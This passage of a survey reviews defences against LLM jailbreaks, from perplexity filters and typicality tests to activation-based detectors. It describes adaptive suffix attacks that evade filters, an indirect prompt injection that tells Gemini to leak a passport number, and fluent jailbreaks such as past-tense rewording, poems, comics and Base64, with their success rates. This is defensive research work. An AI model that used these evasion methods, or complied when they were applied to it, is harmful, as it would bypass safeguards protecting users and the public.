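Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five openly available models in 2023. They set each cut-off at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, so no request could trigger the filter without a suffix. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded in 79% of attempts on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, but only 4% on ChatGLM. On every model, at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one.

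The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rates depended heavily on which model supplied the probabilities. The windowed filter flagged about 16% of ordinary instructions with Guanaco and about 2.5% with ChatGLM.

Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by adding a fluency term to the search:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

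Here L_target is the original objective, L_ppl is smaller for more probable suffixes, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A larger α made the suffixes useless as jailbreaks, and the model complied less often than it did with the harmful requests alone.

Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If success and passing the filter were independent, about one in six 10-token suffixes would have done both.

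Jain and colleagues concluded that the search could not find suffixes that both had low perplexity and made the model comply. This surprised them because attacks on image classifiers usually overcome such added constraints easily. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts in any combination, whereas text changes a whole token at a time. Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the optimizers available at the time. Their result shows that one search method failed to find probable suffixes that worked, not that none exist.

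Alon and Kamfonas (2023) examined the false alarms more closely in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with the method of Zou and colleagues and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some that still ended in the search's harmless starting text, which they disregarded. They also measured about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing mathematics, code, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English.

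A single typing error can push a short message over a perplexity filter's cut-off. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" is 137. Changing "good" to "goodd" raises it to 1,045, above a cut-off of 1,000. In a long message, the same error would barely affect the perplexity, which is based on an average over all tokens.

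Alon and Kamfonas used this dependence on length to reduce false alarms. The ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly very short, while attack prompts were longer because they contained both a request and a suffix. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks in their test set. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

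The combined classifier may be less accurate on real traffic. A pasted error log is long and improbable, so it could resemble a suffix attack on both measures. Alon and Kamfonas say that data closer to the full range of real conversations would be better. They ran the attack program as published, without trying to evade the classifier, and counted every prompt with malicious intent as an attack, whether or not it worked on a model.

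### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Later researchers found adaptive attacks that Jain and colleagues had not found. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested a filter whose cut-off was the highest perplexity of any natural prompt in a test set. The filter separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts perfectly. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the attack prompts had much lower perplexity than the natural ones. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because the filter would reject the natural prompts first.

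Boreiko and colleagues examined adaptive attacks more systematically. Their filter uses the table of adjacent token pairs from a trillion tokens of text, and it calculates perplexity over windows of eight tokens:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=j}^{j+7}\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\right)$$

In a bigram model, each token's probability depends only on the token immediately before it, so anyone can look up which pairs caused a rejection, which they can't do with a neural language model.

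The cut-off of 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary prompts through, corresponds to an average of about 10.6 nats per token. This is lenient enough to allow some very rare pairs. Suppose a common pair has a probability of one in 1,000, and a pair almost never seen in the trillion tokens has a probability of one in 100 million. A window with six common pairs and two rare ones has a perplexity of about 18,000 and passes. With five common pairs and three rare ones, the perplexity is about 75,000 and the filter rejects the prompt.

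Even this lenient filter reduced the success rate of unadapted suffix attacks to about zero. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the filter, the strongest method had an average success rate of 0.82, only slightly below the 0.89 without a filter.

Boreiko and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack against filters that use a neural language model's perplexity instead of the cruder table of pairs. The attack had the same success rate, 0.62, but required more computation. They argue that the earlier evidence for perplexity filters had created a false sense of security. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports newly optimized suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for suffixes from the 2023 method.

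A stricter cut-off would stop more attacks but also reject more ordinary prompts. Even at the lenient setting, the filter rejected a large share of text in some languages. Such errors would fall mainly on particular groups of users, so an average false positive rate could understate the problem for them.

### What passing the filter means

A text can pass the pair-based filter without reading like natural language. In the string "the end of the day I was going to be the first time in the world is a lot of people", every adjacent pair is common, but the string has no consistent grammar or subject. Pairs don't show whether a verb agrees with a subject five words earlier, whether a sentence finishes, or whether a suffix relates to the request before it.

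The cut-off is also so lenient that a suffix just below it would still be among the least probable inputs that the filter accepts.

Boreiko and colleagues' results show that a jailbreak can be unnatural to a reader and still too probable for this filter to reject, so they do not place the adapted suffixes within the natural distribution of text. A filter based on a better model of language might exclude more of these intermediate strings. But the result for neural filters shows that switching to a stronger language model is not enough alone, and low perplexity under such a model doesn't guarantee that a person would find the text sensible.

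Unreadable text can also vary greatly in probability. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* describes a search that produces suffixes made mostly of formatting tokens. These suffixes are still nonsensical but have lower perplexity than those from the original method, perhaps because formatting marks are common in training text.

### Readable and unreadable attacks on Gemini

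*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested a perplexity filter against readable and unreadable attacks. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will retrieve, such as an email. In these tests, a user asked one of Google's Gemini models to summarize an email or a calendar entry, and the hidden instruction was to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker could not see the user's conversation, so the same instruction had to work across many conversations.

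The researchers at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter against three automated attacks. Beam Search appends a string of random-looking tokens to an instruction, while TAP and Actor Critic use language models to write and revise readable instructions. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on the smaller version of Gemini 1.5 and 69% on the larger one. It detected none of the TAP or Actor Critic attacks. With windows of 20 tokens, the best length the researchers tried, the filter caught 81% of unreadable attacks in one set without flagging any harmless emails.

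The later tests on Gemini 2.0 are less encouraging, even for unreadable attacks. The table shows the success rate of each method's best hidden instruction for attacks on calendar entries. The filter again had a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Kind of text | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable ending | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
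| TAP | Readable | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

The results for the two models differ at least partly because the researchers measured them differently. For Gemini 1.5, they counted the share of all hidden instructions that the filter detected. For Gemini 2.0, they reported the single most successful instruction. If a filter detects 75% of attacks independently, an attacker who prepares ten has about a 94% chance that at least one will pass. The attacker may need only one, because the same hidden instruction works on many users.

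Adapting Beam Search and TAP made them less successful. The researchers suspect that a defended model gives the search less useful guidance, even though successful attacks still exist. An attacker can try both versions and use the better one, so the higher figure in each row is more relevant. By that measure, the filter made almost no difference to Beam Search or TAP, but it reduced Actor Critic's success rate from 96.8% to 75.0%. That drop is odd because Actor Critic writes readable text, but some of its most effective instructions may have contained improbable wording.

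The Gemini 1.5 result on readable attacks agrees with that of Alon and Kamfonas, who detected none of the jailbreaks written by people. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) even found readable planted documents that were more predictable than genuine financial texts.

### Uses for an imperfect filter

A perplexity filter is still useful against attackers who do not adapt. Many people who use a suffix will have copied it from a paper or a website, and may lack the skill or computing power to produce another. Alon and Kamfonas similarly argue for defences that work against attackers with modest budgets. Producing their 1,407 attack prompts took 50 hours on a high-end graphics processor, before any attempt to evade a filter.

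Computing perplexity also takes almost no extra computation if the system makes token probabilities available, because a language model already calculates them as it processes a prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* makes this point but warns that there may be no single cut-off and window length that suits every subject.

False alarms matter less if the system does something milder than refusing. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to a second model that paraphrases them. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning of an ordinary question, but it would probably destroy the exact token sequence that an unreadable suffix depends on. Cherepanova and Zou's finding that changing one token broke most gibberish prompts supports this, although their prompts were not optimized to survive changes. Paraphrasing every prompt can make answers worse, so it makes sense to paraphrase only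 the few that the filter flags.

Jain and colleagues also suggest using the filter to identify malicious users. If it flags 1% of ordinary prompts, someone who sends 50 a day should trigger it about once every two days. Someone testing suffixes might trigger it dozens of times in an hour. A programmer who pastes error logs all afternoon could produce a similar record, so frequent flags would justify a closer look at the account but wouldn't prove an attack.

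## Fluent jailbreaks that read like ordinary requests

Jailbreaks written in ordinary prose contain no garbled suffix for a perplexity filter to detect. They mostly reframe or reword a request while keeping its aim.

### The main kinds

Role-play jailbreaks put the harmful request inside a story or assign the model a character who would answer it. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) placed harmful requests in three-panel comics and asked 20 models to complete the story. On Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most effective type of comic succeeded for 78.5% of requests, compared with 29.0% for the same requests in plain text. On GPT-5.1, the figures were 26.0% and 6.5%. Text-only versions of the stories had much of the same effect, and on some models they worked as well as the comics or better.

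Attackers can also use persuasion, supporting the request with an appeal to authority or supposed evidence. *LJ-Bench* (2026) compared ten attacks on Gemini and GPT models. On every Gemini model, a single rewrite using one of five persuasion techniques was nearly as effective as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt until it works.

Changing a request's tense alters it much less. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o, then a leading model, complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% of the past-tense questions on the first attempt, and 88% within 20 attempts. Newer systems have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that past-tense wording alone succeeded in up to 41% of cases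 on the image generator GPT-Image-2, and future-tense wording in up to 20%.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models, most of them released in 2025. The poems jailbroke the models 62% of the time on average. When a language model converted 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, the rate was about 43%. It is less clear how much of this is due to the verse, because the paper describes the increase over prose as up to threefold in one place and up to eighteenfold in another.

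Attackers also translate requests into languages that were rare in the model's training text. But *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks using such languages or ciphers produced worse answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, probably because the models handle such text poorly.

Finally, an attacker can spread a request over several turns, so that each message looks harmless and only the whole conversation reveals the aim. *Automating Deception* (2025) ran attacks of this kind with and without the earlier messages. The earlier messages raised the average success rate on GPT-4o by 12.1 percentage points, but the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero either way. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Three of the four succeeded on the first message, so the extra turns mattered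 in only one.

### When refusal competes with other goals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for these failures. One is that developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, if a prompt tells the chatbot to finish a story in which an expert is about to explain something, the most probable next sentence is an explanation, while a refusal would be unlikely and would disobey the instruction.

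The mathematics of a common training method shows how this could happen even if the model has learned that the request is harmful. The developer rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. If π₀ is the earlier model, r(x, y) the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model satisfies

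$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for complying by 5β. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁵, or about 148. If the earlier model was ten times as likely to comply with a plain request as to refuse it, the trained model will refuse about 94% of the time. But suppose the attacker puts the request in a story that made the earlier model 10,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse. With the same rewards, the trained model will refuse only about 1.5% of the time.

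Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. One attack told the model to begin its answer with a phrase that a refusal would be unlikely to follow. It worked on GPT-4 for seven of the requests (22%), and replacing the phrase with a neutral greeting reduced this to two (6%). Another attack set rules that excluded the usual ways of refusing. It worked for eight requests (25%), and for none when the rules were reversed. These numbers are small, but they fit the explanation. The suffix search of Zou and colleagues also tries to make the model start by agreeing.

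The comics provide further, weaker evidence. Tan and colleagues paired the harmful requests with harmless ones on the same sensitive topics. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused 18% of the harmless requests in plain text but at most 2% with any type of comic. If a story creates pressure to continue, it should reduce refusals of harmless requests too. But a story could also reduce them by making sensitive subjects harder to recognise.

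Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not resolve the conflict, because it comes from the training objective. But its effect varies a lot between models. Tan and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the comics worked, and found success rates of 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 39.0% for GPT-5.1. Developers evidently have some control over how often models comply instead of refusing.

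### When safety training covers too little

The other proposed cause is mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training did not cover, and so has not learned to refuse requests in those forms. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable, and it complied with 34% of the requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not work out what the requests meant.

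The past-tense attack is a better test for readable prompts. If the problem is that safety training doesn't cover such prompts, adding examples should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 other requests.

| Share of refusals in the added training data | Success of past-tense attack | Harmless borderline requests refused |
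|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests outside the added training data, as the coverage explanation predicts. But wrong refusals also rose, which makes the result harder to interpret. In mixtures with 5% refusals or more, the model may partly have learned to refuse anything about a sensitive subject. The 2% mixture is the most informative because it cut the attack's success by two thirds while adding only three percentage points of wrong refusals.

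Coverage must involve more than similarity to the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that safety training tends to carry over from one language to another, even though translation changes every word of a request and a change of tense changes only a few. They also looked at summaries of the reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. In successful attacks, the summaries mentioned that a past-tense question might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. These failures came from misjudging a danger that the reasoning had identified, rather than from never having learned to refuse questions in that form.

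Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) claim in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that attacks combining several tricks are evidence for mismatched generalization. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 14.3% with one trick to 71.4% with three. However, these percentages represent one and five harm categories out of seven, and combining just two of the tricks also reached 71.4%. The tricks included an expert persona and an educational framing, which could also work by making refusal compete with helpfulness.

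The two causes often overlap. A poem, for example, is an unusual form for a harmful request and also invites the model to continue in the same spirit. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood".

Training against one kind of jailbreak can work very well without protecting against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and even refused a harmless request presented the same way. Yet at least one of their other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests. They conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as capable as the model they protect, since a content classifier can't reject an encoded request that it is unable to read.

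### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues tested how well defences that inspect or alter prompts work against fluent jailbreaks. They ran their 100 public prompts on six open-weight models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 complied with 56. The table shows the average success rate across all six models for each defence that works on single prompts.

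| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what remains | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.66% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt in seven ways and takes a majority vote | 16.00% |
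| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text | 11.53% |

Most of these methods rely on an attack being fragile or confined to one part of the prompt, as a gibberish suffix is, but a fluent jailbreak is neither. Under Erase-and-Check, deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the text did not change the average success rate. Rewriting a prompt preserves its meaning, which carried the attack in these prompts.

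The perplexity signal never fired in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from 600 conversations, each scored at five cut-offs, so they are not 3,000 separate attacks. A separate rule based on a ratio of tokens stopped another 803 records. Pratap and colleagues did not measure how many harmless prompts this rule would stop, so it is hard to say whether it is a useful defence. They say the jailbreaks had perplexities at or below those of ordinary prompts, but do not report the ordinary values.

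Small differences in the table mean little. A perplexity filter does not alter the prompt, so it can't make a model more likely to comply, yet the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0% without a defence to 5% with the filter. That increase probably reflects variation between runs or in the automatic judge. The rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM is less likely to be chance, but Pratap and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the many comparisons they made.

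Pratap and colleagues tested the sixth defence, a monitor that checks the conversation after each turn, on 6,000 four-turn attacks. These and the 7,800 single-prompt records make up the audit's total of 13,800. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of conversations, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful ones. It also flagged 15.1% of the unsuccessful ones. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, so flagging them may be correct.

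The four-turn attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all 100 single prompts. Against the other three models with a perfect record on single prompts, the rates were 5.0%, 21.0% and 34.9%. Developers may well have trained their models against publicly circulated prompts, in which case the perfect records are weak evidence that the models would refuse new prompts. The models are also fairly small, so the success rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems. The failure of the perplexity signal depends less on which model is attacked, because it concerns the wording of the prompts.

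### Training a program to find readable prompts

Fluent jailbreaks don't have to come from people. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to do the reverse of answering. Given a response y, the investigator proposes a prompt x that would lead the target model to produce it. It first learns from real prompts and the target's responses to them. Further training then favours prompts that make the chosen response more likely, with extra terms that reward fluency and variety. If these terms have equal weight with the main one, the ideal investigator samples prompts from

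$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

where p(x) is the probability of the prompt as text and p(y | x) is the probability that it produces the response.

The gibberish search has no term for p(x), the probability of the prompt. Suppose a 20-token gibberish prompt has a surprisal of 9 nats per token and produces the response 90% of the time, while a readable prompt of the same length has a surprisal of 3 nats per token and produces it 1% of the time. The gibberish search ranks the first higher, but the ideal investigator includes p(x) and so weights the second about 10⁵⁰ times more heavily.

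Li and colleagues used an investigator model to write jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests. Taking the best of 25 prompts for each request, they achieved a 100% success rate against Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The investigator's prompts were less successful on models it had not trained against, with rates of 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% or 28% on GPT-4o, depending on where in the input the prompt was placed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge produces some false positives.

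They also used investigators to make Llama-3.1 8B repeat common misconceptions, for example that bulls get angry at the colour red. This worked for 85% of the 3,600 targets, again with 25 attempts each. An investigator trained only to imitate prompts reached 82%, compared with 42% for jailbreaks, where further training raised the rate to 98% or more. Misconceptions therefore seem much easier than jailbreaks to elicit with unoptimized prompts. However, 85% is probably too high as a measure of false beliefs. One target was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, which the investigator elicited with a message from a character who had just been bitten. A model that plays along with such a message may only be telling a story.

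### Which attacks work better

In the Gemini tests described earlier, neither readable nor unreadable attacks had a clear advantage when no defence was used. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two commercial models with their past-tense questions and with suffixes that other researchers had optimized on Vicuna. Both attacks had a 47% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the past-tense questions succeeded 65% of the time and the suffixes 1%.

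Resistance to suffix attacks may not help at all against readable attacks. R2D2, an open model, was trained specifically against suffix attacks, yet past-tense questions succeeded for 98% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. However, R2D2 was an easy target in general, since it also complied with 23% of the direct requests.

The choice of judge can change both an attack's measured success rate and how attacks rank. The 65% success rate for past-tense questions on GPT-4o was measured with Llama-3 70B as judge, and it rose to 88% with GPT-4 as judge. On R2D2, past-tense questions did better than future-tense ones when GPT-4 was the judge (98% vs. 94%), but worse when Llama-3 70B was (56% vs. 65%). In *LJ-Bench*, though, four judges ranked the attacks consistently. Tan and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 2,869 answers and found the judges least reliable on answers that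 were sensitive but harmless. A majority vote of the judges had a false positive rate of 23% and missed 42% of harmful answers.

Papers also define success differently. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, without grading its quality. Bisconti and colleagues counted any answer that went along with a harmful request, even if it contained no usable instructions. A 62% success rate for poems and a 34% rate for Base64 therefore don't show that poems are the stronger attack.

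### Readable but rarely sent

The prompts in Pratap and colleagues' audit averaged about 400 tokens. One of them is a survival story with a cast of experts, rules about who answers which question, and a ban on warnings. Each sentence is ordinary English and the prompt is probable as text, but few people would write one like it unless they wanted to get around a refusal.

Past-tense questions, by contrast, are short and resemble ones that history students, crime writers and documentary viewers ask. A past-tense jailbreak may therefore be natural in both senses, and its wording may show no sign of the attacker's purpose.

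Collections of real conversations can be used to measure how common each kind is, but they also include messages from attackers. Li and colleagues used WildChat because its prompts are diverse and natural, and warned that some might be attacks written by people. When they repeated the training on UltraChat, a collection of computer-generated conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The investigator may have learned tricks that work on many models from real attacks in WildChat, although the two collections differ in other ways too. The comparison doesn't show what share of WildChat conversations contain jailbreaks.

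The sources of public jailbreaks don't show how often people send them to chatbots either. Pratap and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and Wei and colleagues took some of theirs from a website where users vote for the best ones, which shows only that people share and copy jailbreaks. Estimating the rate would require labeling a random sample of conversations and counting each kind of jailbreak separately. Even if a careful search of WildChat's 3.2 million conversations found no examples of one kind, that would only show that its rate is probably below about one in a million. At a large service, that could still mean many cases a day.

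A filter based on real traffic might catch some fluent jailbreaks that a perplexity filter misses, such as the long survival story, but many people also use chatbots for harmless fiction and games. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless conversations sets up a detailed cast of characters, and one in 100,000 conversations is a jailbreak that does the same. A filter that blocked every conversation with such a cast would reject about 100 harmless conversations for every jailbreak. The ratio would probably be far worse for past-tense questions, because most people who ask them only want to know about the past.

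## Detecting unusual inputs by other means than perplexity

Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, and an input can be unusual in other ways. Researchers first looked for signs of this in images, and later in the internal workings of language models.

### Detectors that score an image

A generative model of images can assign any image a probability density, much as a language model assigns a text a probability. A simple detector uses such a model, trained on ordinary photographs, to reject images with a low density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) mentions an early detector of adversarial examples that relied on the generative model PixelCNN. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of various kinds and defeated all of them with adaptive attacks.

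A filter that rejects low-density inputs can fail even when nobody is attacking. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of things such as dogs and trucks, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per input value, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Over all 3,072 values the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. The filter would therefore discard CIFAR-10 pictures before house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers the higher density, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density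 than house numbers.

### Why the most probable image is not a typical one

A year later, the same group proposed an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). They distinguish the region of highest density from the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. In high-dimensional spaces, the two can be far apart.

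Suppose each of an image's d values varies independently around medium grey, following a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Plain grey then has the highest density, but a typical sample lies about σ√d away from it. With d = 3,072, that is 55σ, and almost every sample is within 2σ of that distance. Plain grey has e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical sample, but there is so much less space near the centre than further out that the chance of a sample falling within even half the typical distance is about one in 10⁴²⁶, and samples look like static rather than plain grey.

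House numbers may similarly lie in a region of high density that contains almost none of the model's samples. In support of this, Nalisnick and colleagues note that the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number. They therefore proposed rejecting images whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. If H is the average of −log p(x) over ordinary images, their test for a single image rejects it when

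$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| > \varepsilon$$

The test solved many of the difficult cases, but how well it worked on the same pair of data sets varied drastically between generative models. Nalisnick and colleagues present the explanation as a conjecture, and mention that another group had considered typicality and decided it was not crucial. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define for distributions much more complicated than this Gaussian.

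An attacker could also pass the test, because it checks only one number. In the Gaussian example, a plain image that is lighter than medium grey by exactly σ everywhere lies at a distance of σ√d and passes, although no sample would be that uniform. Perplexity filters have a related gap, since they let through text with very low perplexity. A prompt that repeats one word a hundred times therefore passes, although hardly anyone writes like that.

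### Whether detection is easier than classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector of adversarial images can be turned into a good classifier. Many researchers had hoped that detecting these images would be easier than labelling them correctly. A detector is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a detector, one can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image.

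The classifier first runs the detector and returns its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image. Suppose an attacker has moved an image x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search is bound to succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other accepted image x′ first, but

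$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so x′ lies within the distance at which the detector is robust, and its label must be correct.

This search is computationally intractable on a real network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited by data, not computing power, and the construction needs no additional data. A surprising claim about a detector therefore deserves as much doubt as the equivalent claim about a classifier. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data achieved about 79%.

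He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% against perturbations of length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that length. Most of the 12 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Another detector was said to work on handwritten digits even for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. No detector can succeed at that distance, because the attacker can turn one digit into another.

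Tramèr also compared defences with mathematically proven robustness. The best proven classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a proven detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Detection therefore seems easier, but only in that it tolerates changes about twice as large.

The theorem doesn't settle the question for text. It holds for any proper measure of distance, including the number of changed tokens, but a fluent jailbreak can reword the entire request. A distance large enough to include such rewording also includes harmless requests, which is the same problem as with the handwritten digits. The classifier in the theorem also has to recover the correct label. A self-driving car needs that label even after it rejects an image of a stop sign, but a chatbot can respond correctly to a harmful request by refusing it. A good jailbreak detector would therefore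 not imply the kind of breakthrough that Tramèr found implausible, and whether one exists has to be tested by experiment.

### Outliers inside the model

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A jailbreak that looks ordinary as text might still produce unusual activations. To check for this, a detector can record the activations of many harmless prompts and measure how far a new prompt's activations z are from their average μ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

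$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

where Σ describes how harmless activations vary. The formula counts a deviation relative to the normal variation in its direction. If harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 contributes 0.1 to the distance in the first direction and 10 in the second.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested this on LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. A detector based on 414 harmless examples gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt 99.4% of the time. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the 414 examples. The paper also tested JailDAM, an earlier detector trained only on harmless inputs, after adding unfamiliar harmless material, such as questions about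 medical images, to the test set. JailDAM still caught 95% of attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57% because it flagged unfamiliar harmless inputs as attacks.

The paper's remedy is to also measure the distance to known attacks and subtract it from the distance to harmless prompts. Suppose a medical question is 9 units from the nearest group of harmless prompts and 15 from the nearest group of attacks. A detector that rejects anything more than 8 units from the harmless prompts would block it, but the difference of −6 marks it as harmless. On LLaVA, one version caught 97.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs, while another caught 94.1% and flagged 10.1%. Both failed on a set of multi-turn attacks until they had training examples, although five to ten examples greatly improved detection. These detectors therefore rely partly on an input's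 resemblance to known attacks, not only on how unusual it is.

Other detectors look at how a prompt frames its request. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to separate activations into one part for the goal and another for the framing, then looked for outliers in the framing part alone. GPT-4.1 wrote most of their test prompts, which combined various goals and framings. The better of their two detectors was between 74% and 94% accurate on eight models, compared with 59% to 75% for the closest earlier method. But harmless fiction uses many of the same framings, so a detector that ignores the goal may wrongly flag real users who write stories.

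Activations can also help to stop a jailbreak. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts were clearly separable in the activations of eight models. They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and made it skip the layers where a prompt's activations looked most like those of a jailbreak. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as blocked, and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training ones, and none had optimized suffixes, so the method may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

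### Thresholds that fail on real users

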